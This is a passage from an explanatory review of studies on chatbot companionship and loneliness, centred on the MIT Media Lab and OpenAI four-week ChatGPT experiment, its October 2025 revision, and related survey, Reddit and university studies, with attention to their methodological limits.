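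The two papers differ on who is most at risk. Liu and colleagues suggest that chatbots may benefit people with strong social networks and harm isolated people. In the later survey, people with smaller networks were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the link between companionship use and lower well-being was about equally strong whatever the size of the network (p = 0.51 for the difference). Intense use was linked to higher well-being most clearly among people with small networks, the reverse of what Liu's team would expect. Zhang and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that heavy use weakens the benefits of having friends. They surveyed people only once, so their data cannot show which interpretation is right, or whether unhappy people turn to chatbots for company.

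## The four-week ChatGPT experiment and related team studies

The survey measured people only once, so it could not distinguish lonely people who turn to chatbots from people whom chatbots make lonely. In 2025 the Media Lab and OpenAI published an experiment in which they assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks and tracked their loneliness. Liu was the second author, after Fang, though author order alone doesn't establish what Liu did.

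The paper has two versions with different main results. In March 2025 the team reported that voice conversations had benefits over text, but that these benefits faded with heavy use. In October 2025 they reported that neither voice nor any other assigned condition had a significant effect, and that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The October version replaces the earlier one, but much of the writing about the experiment describes the March results.

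### Design

According to the companion paper from OpenAI, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the researchers recruited 2,539 people through CloudResearch and paid $100 to each of the 981 who completed the study. Participants got a special ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and agreed to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They could also use it as much as they liked for anything else.

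The nine conditions combined three modes of conversation with three kinds of topic:

- **Mode:** Some participants could only type. Others had a neutral voice, which the researchers had instructed to be professional and emotionally distant, or an engaging voice with a livelier personality than ChatGPT's default.
- **Topic:** The personal group received a daily prompt such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. The non-personal group received practical prompts, such as how to budget. The open-ended group chose their own topics.

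Each condition had about 109 people. People in the voice groups could also type, so the modes overlapped somewhat. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

The team registered its questions in advance and chose four outcomes: loneliness, socialization (measured with the Lubben network scale), emotional dependence and problematic use. It used a different scale for problematic use than Liu's survey did, so those scores are not comparable. The team measured loneliness and socialization at the start but first measured dependence and problematic use after a week, so it did not capture any change in those two during the first week.

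Every group used ChatGPT, so the experiment could compare ways of using it but could not show whether using it was better than not using it. In the March analysis, participants were on average a little less lonely after four weeks and socialized less. Either change could have come from ChatGPT, from taking part in a study, or from something else that month.

### The March results

The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after adjusting for how long people used ChatGPT, both voice groups were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than people who typed. This advantage faded as people spent more time with ChatGPT. Among heavier users, those who used the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than those who typed. OpenAI summarized the results as better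 well-being with brief voice use and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use.

Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than open-ended conversations, but with less dependence and less problematic use. These differences disappeared among people who used ChatGPT for longer.

The weak point in this analysis is the adjustment for time. The researchers assigned the mode at random, but participants decided how long to talk after they knew their mode, so adjusting for time can undo the fair comparison that random assignment creates. Suppose the engaging voice was so entertaining that people who weren't lonely used it for ten minutes a day, while only lonely people were willing to type for that long. Comparing ten-minute voice users with ten-minute text users would then make voice appear to reduce loneliness, even if it had helped nobody.

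The conditions may have affected how long people talked. Among the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic.

### The October revision

In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". They do not explain there why the effects reported in March disappeared. The adjustment for time is one possible reason.

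According to the companion paper, the engaging voice showed more emotional cues, such as affection or personal questions, than the neutral voice, but the people talking to it did not show more in return. This adds to the doubts about the upward half of the feedback loop that Pataranutaporn and Liu proposed in 2023.

The absence of a significant effect doesn't prove the conditions were equivalent. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. A large average difference between voice and text is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one. It could also have missed an effect in a minority of users, which is the kind one would expect from Liu's "it depends."

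The result also applies only to light use, not to people who spend every evening with a companion chatbot. In the March figures, participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

### Time spent and worse outcomes

The main positive finding in October is that people who voluntarily used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned to. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this finding does not establish that heavy use does harm. For this question, the experiment is an observational study, much like Liu's survey except that it measured people more than once.

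The repeated measurements help somewhat because the March analysis accounted for how lonely each person was at the start. The result is therefore not simply that lonely people used ChatGPT more and were still lonely at the end. But a starting score doesn't reflect later events. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and the data would look the same as if ChatGPT had caused the loneliness.

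The link was also small. The March coefficient for daily use and loneliness was 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. Even if that applies to each extra minute a day, someone who used ChatGPT for twice the average time would score only about 1.3 points higher than an average user on the full ULS-8, which runs from 8 to 32. Loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end far better. Its coefficient was 0.877, so most of a one-point difference between two people remained a month later.

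Part of the link between heavier use and higher scores for dependence and problematic use may be almost automatic, because both scales measure a person's relationship with the chatbot and someone who hardly uses it has little to report. Loneliness and socialization are better tests of harm because a person can score badly on them without ever using ChatGPT.

Phang and colleagues also divided participants into ten equal groups by total time spent using ChatGPT. The groups with the most use showed significant falls in socialization and rises in dependence and problematic use. They did not list loneliness among these changes, although it rose with use in the regression. Most participants used ChatGPT for about as long as the study required, so these results depend heavily on a few people who used it much more.

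The revised abstract adds that people who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more social attraction to it, had higher emotional dependence and problematic use. These are also correlations. Trust might lead to dependence, but depending on a chatbot also gives people a reason to trust it.

A direct test of whether talking longer makes people lonelier would randomly assign the amount of use, for instance five minutes a day for one group and an hour for another. The existing conditions allow a weaker test. If the engaging voice made people talk longer, and talking longer made them lonelier, the engaging voice group should have ended up lonelier. No significant difference appeared, but most people in every group stayed near five minutes a day, so an effect on the group's average would have been hard to detect.

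### ChatGPT use outside the experiment

The companion paper also covers people who used ChatGPT on their own initiative. Its four primary authors work at OpenAI, and Liu is one of seven contributing authors from the Media Lab. The team analyzed more than 3 million voice conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day.

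A language model checked each conversation for five broad themes, including loneliness and dependence, and nobody read the conversations themselves. If the model found a relevant theme, it looked for more specific signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Such software makes mistakes, but its results were somewhat related to what users reported. Among about 400 people with both model results and self-reports, those who considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations in which the model found emotional content.

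The main finding is that this content is concentrated in a small number of people. The team examined about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English. For most of the signs, the majority of these users showed them rarely or never, while a few in the top tenth showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most power users' habits stayed level or became less emotional, though a minority's became more emotional.

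ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so a pattern that affected one user in a thousand would affect more than 400,000 people. An experiment with 981 participants would include about one such user.

The two parts of the companion paper also show how much difference random assignment can make. In an early sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the experiment, the chatbot's messages showed more of these signs in text than with either voice. The most likely explanation is that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which makes voice itself look more emotional than it is. Similar self-selection could exaggerate the apparent harm of heavy use.

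### People with AI partners on Reddit

Liu was also the fifth of six authors on *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025), a study of the kind of users the experiment mostly missed. It analyzed a Reddit community of the same name, where more than 27,000 members discuss relationships with chatbots. The researchers collected the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic, and a language model classified each one on 19 questions, such as how the relationship began and what benefits or harms the writer described.

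About 250 posts explained how the relationship began, and in roughly 60% of them it had grown unplanned out of something else, most often practical work. ChatGPT was the partner in 36.7% of all posts, compared with 2.6% for Character.ai and 1.6% for Replika. Replika users have their own forum, which may partly explain the gap. Still, the figures support the decision to study ChatGPT, since a general assistant can become a companion without being marketed as one.

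The posts were mostly positive. A quarter described a clear overall benefit to the writer's life, and 3.0% described a clear harm. The most common benefit was reduced loneliness (12.2% of posts), and the most common harm was emotional dependence or addiction (9.5%). Both can occur in people with good or poor social lives. A member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to a companion was restful and left more energy for human friends. Another described losing access to a companion for a week as crushing.

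Roughly one in six posts was about coping with loss or with updates that changed a companion's personality. Such distress is a sign of emotional dependence, and it can affect people who otherwise feel the relationship is good for them.

These percentages describe popular posts, not users. The community is moderated to be supportive, its members vote posts up, and people who gave up their companions unhappily have little reason to write there. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias, but their summary overstates some results. It says 72.1% of users are single, but in the detailed results that figure covers posts whose writers were single or did not mention a partner. Likewise, the 71.0% who "report no negative effects" are posts that mentioned none.

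The classifications are also uncertain. When the team repeated them with a second language model, the two sets of results agreed only moderately, with scores of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. The study is most useful for describing how such relationships develop and what people value or fear in them, but it can't establish how common benefit and harm are.

### Other experiments on loneliness

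Unlike the ChatGPT experiment, Guingrich and Graziano's Replika experiment included a group that used no chatbot, and it found no difference in loneliness between that group and the Replika users. Together, the two experiments suggest that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day over three or four weeks makes little difference to loneliness on average. However, Guingrich and Graziano had only 183 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect.

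Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion. In a passage quoted by Stanford Social Innovation Review, they write that AI companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness", at least over a day and a week. This is compatible with the other experiments because De Freitas's team measured how lonely people felt at the time, while the ULS-8 measures how often people feel isolated in general. Conversations could make someone feel better every evening without changing their ULS-8 score at the end of the month.

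Fang's team compared ways of using ChatGPT with one another. The experiment would therefore have found no difference between conditions if they had all eased loneliness equally or all worsened it equally.

In a 2026 experiment, psychologists at the University of British Columbia had some first-year students text a randomly chosen person and others talk to a chatbot that the researchers had helped to build. They chose first-year students because the move to university puts them at risk of loneliness, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media reports that only texting with a person had a significant effect. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, said that students have many chances to meet people and that chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some of the elderly. Liu plans to study loneliness in older adults.

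The same laboratory also surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. As in Fang's experiment, people who reported more chatbot use tended to be lonelier. Researchers can detect slower changes over a year than over four weeks, but these participants also chose how much to use a chatbot, so the link has the same two possible explanations.

### Press and official use

Journalists covered the ChatGPT experiment widely in March 2025, when only the first version of the paper existed. MIT Media Lab's list of the coverage includes reports that frequent users experience more loneliness and emotional dependence. The revised paper still supports this finding as a correlation. It no longer supports the benefits of voice, which the public summaries from OpenAI and MIT Media Lab still include.

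Pataranutaporn told a reporter, in a feature that MIT Media Lab reproduces, that "in the short term, this thing can actually have a positive impact", but that the long term needed thought. The revised results weaken the case for a short-term benefit. Participants became slightly less lonely on average, but the experiment had no group that used no chatbot, so nobody can attribute the change to ChatGPT.

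The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts prepared for governments, treats the evidence on AI companions as early and mixed. It cites research that associates heavy use with loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with people, as well as studies that found reduced loneliness or no measurable social effect. It describes the findings on heavy use as associations, which is compatible with the October version of the experiment.
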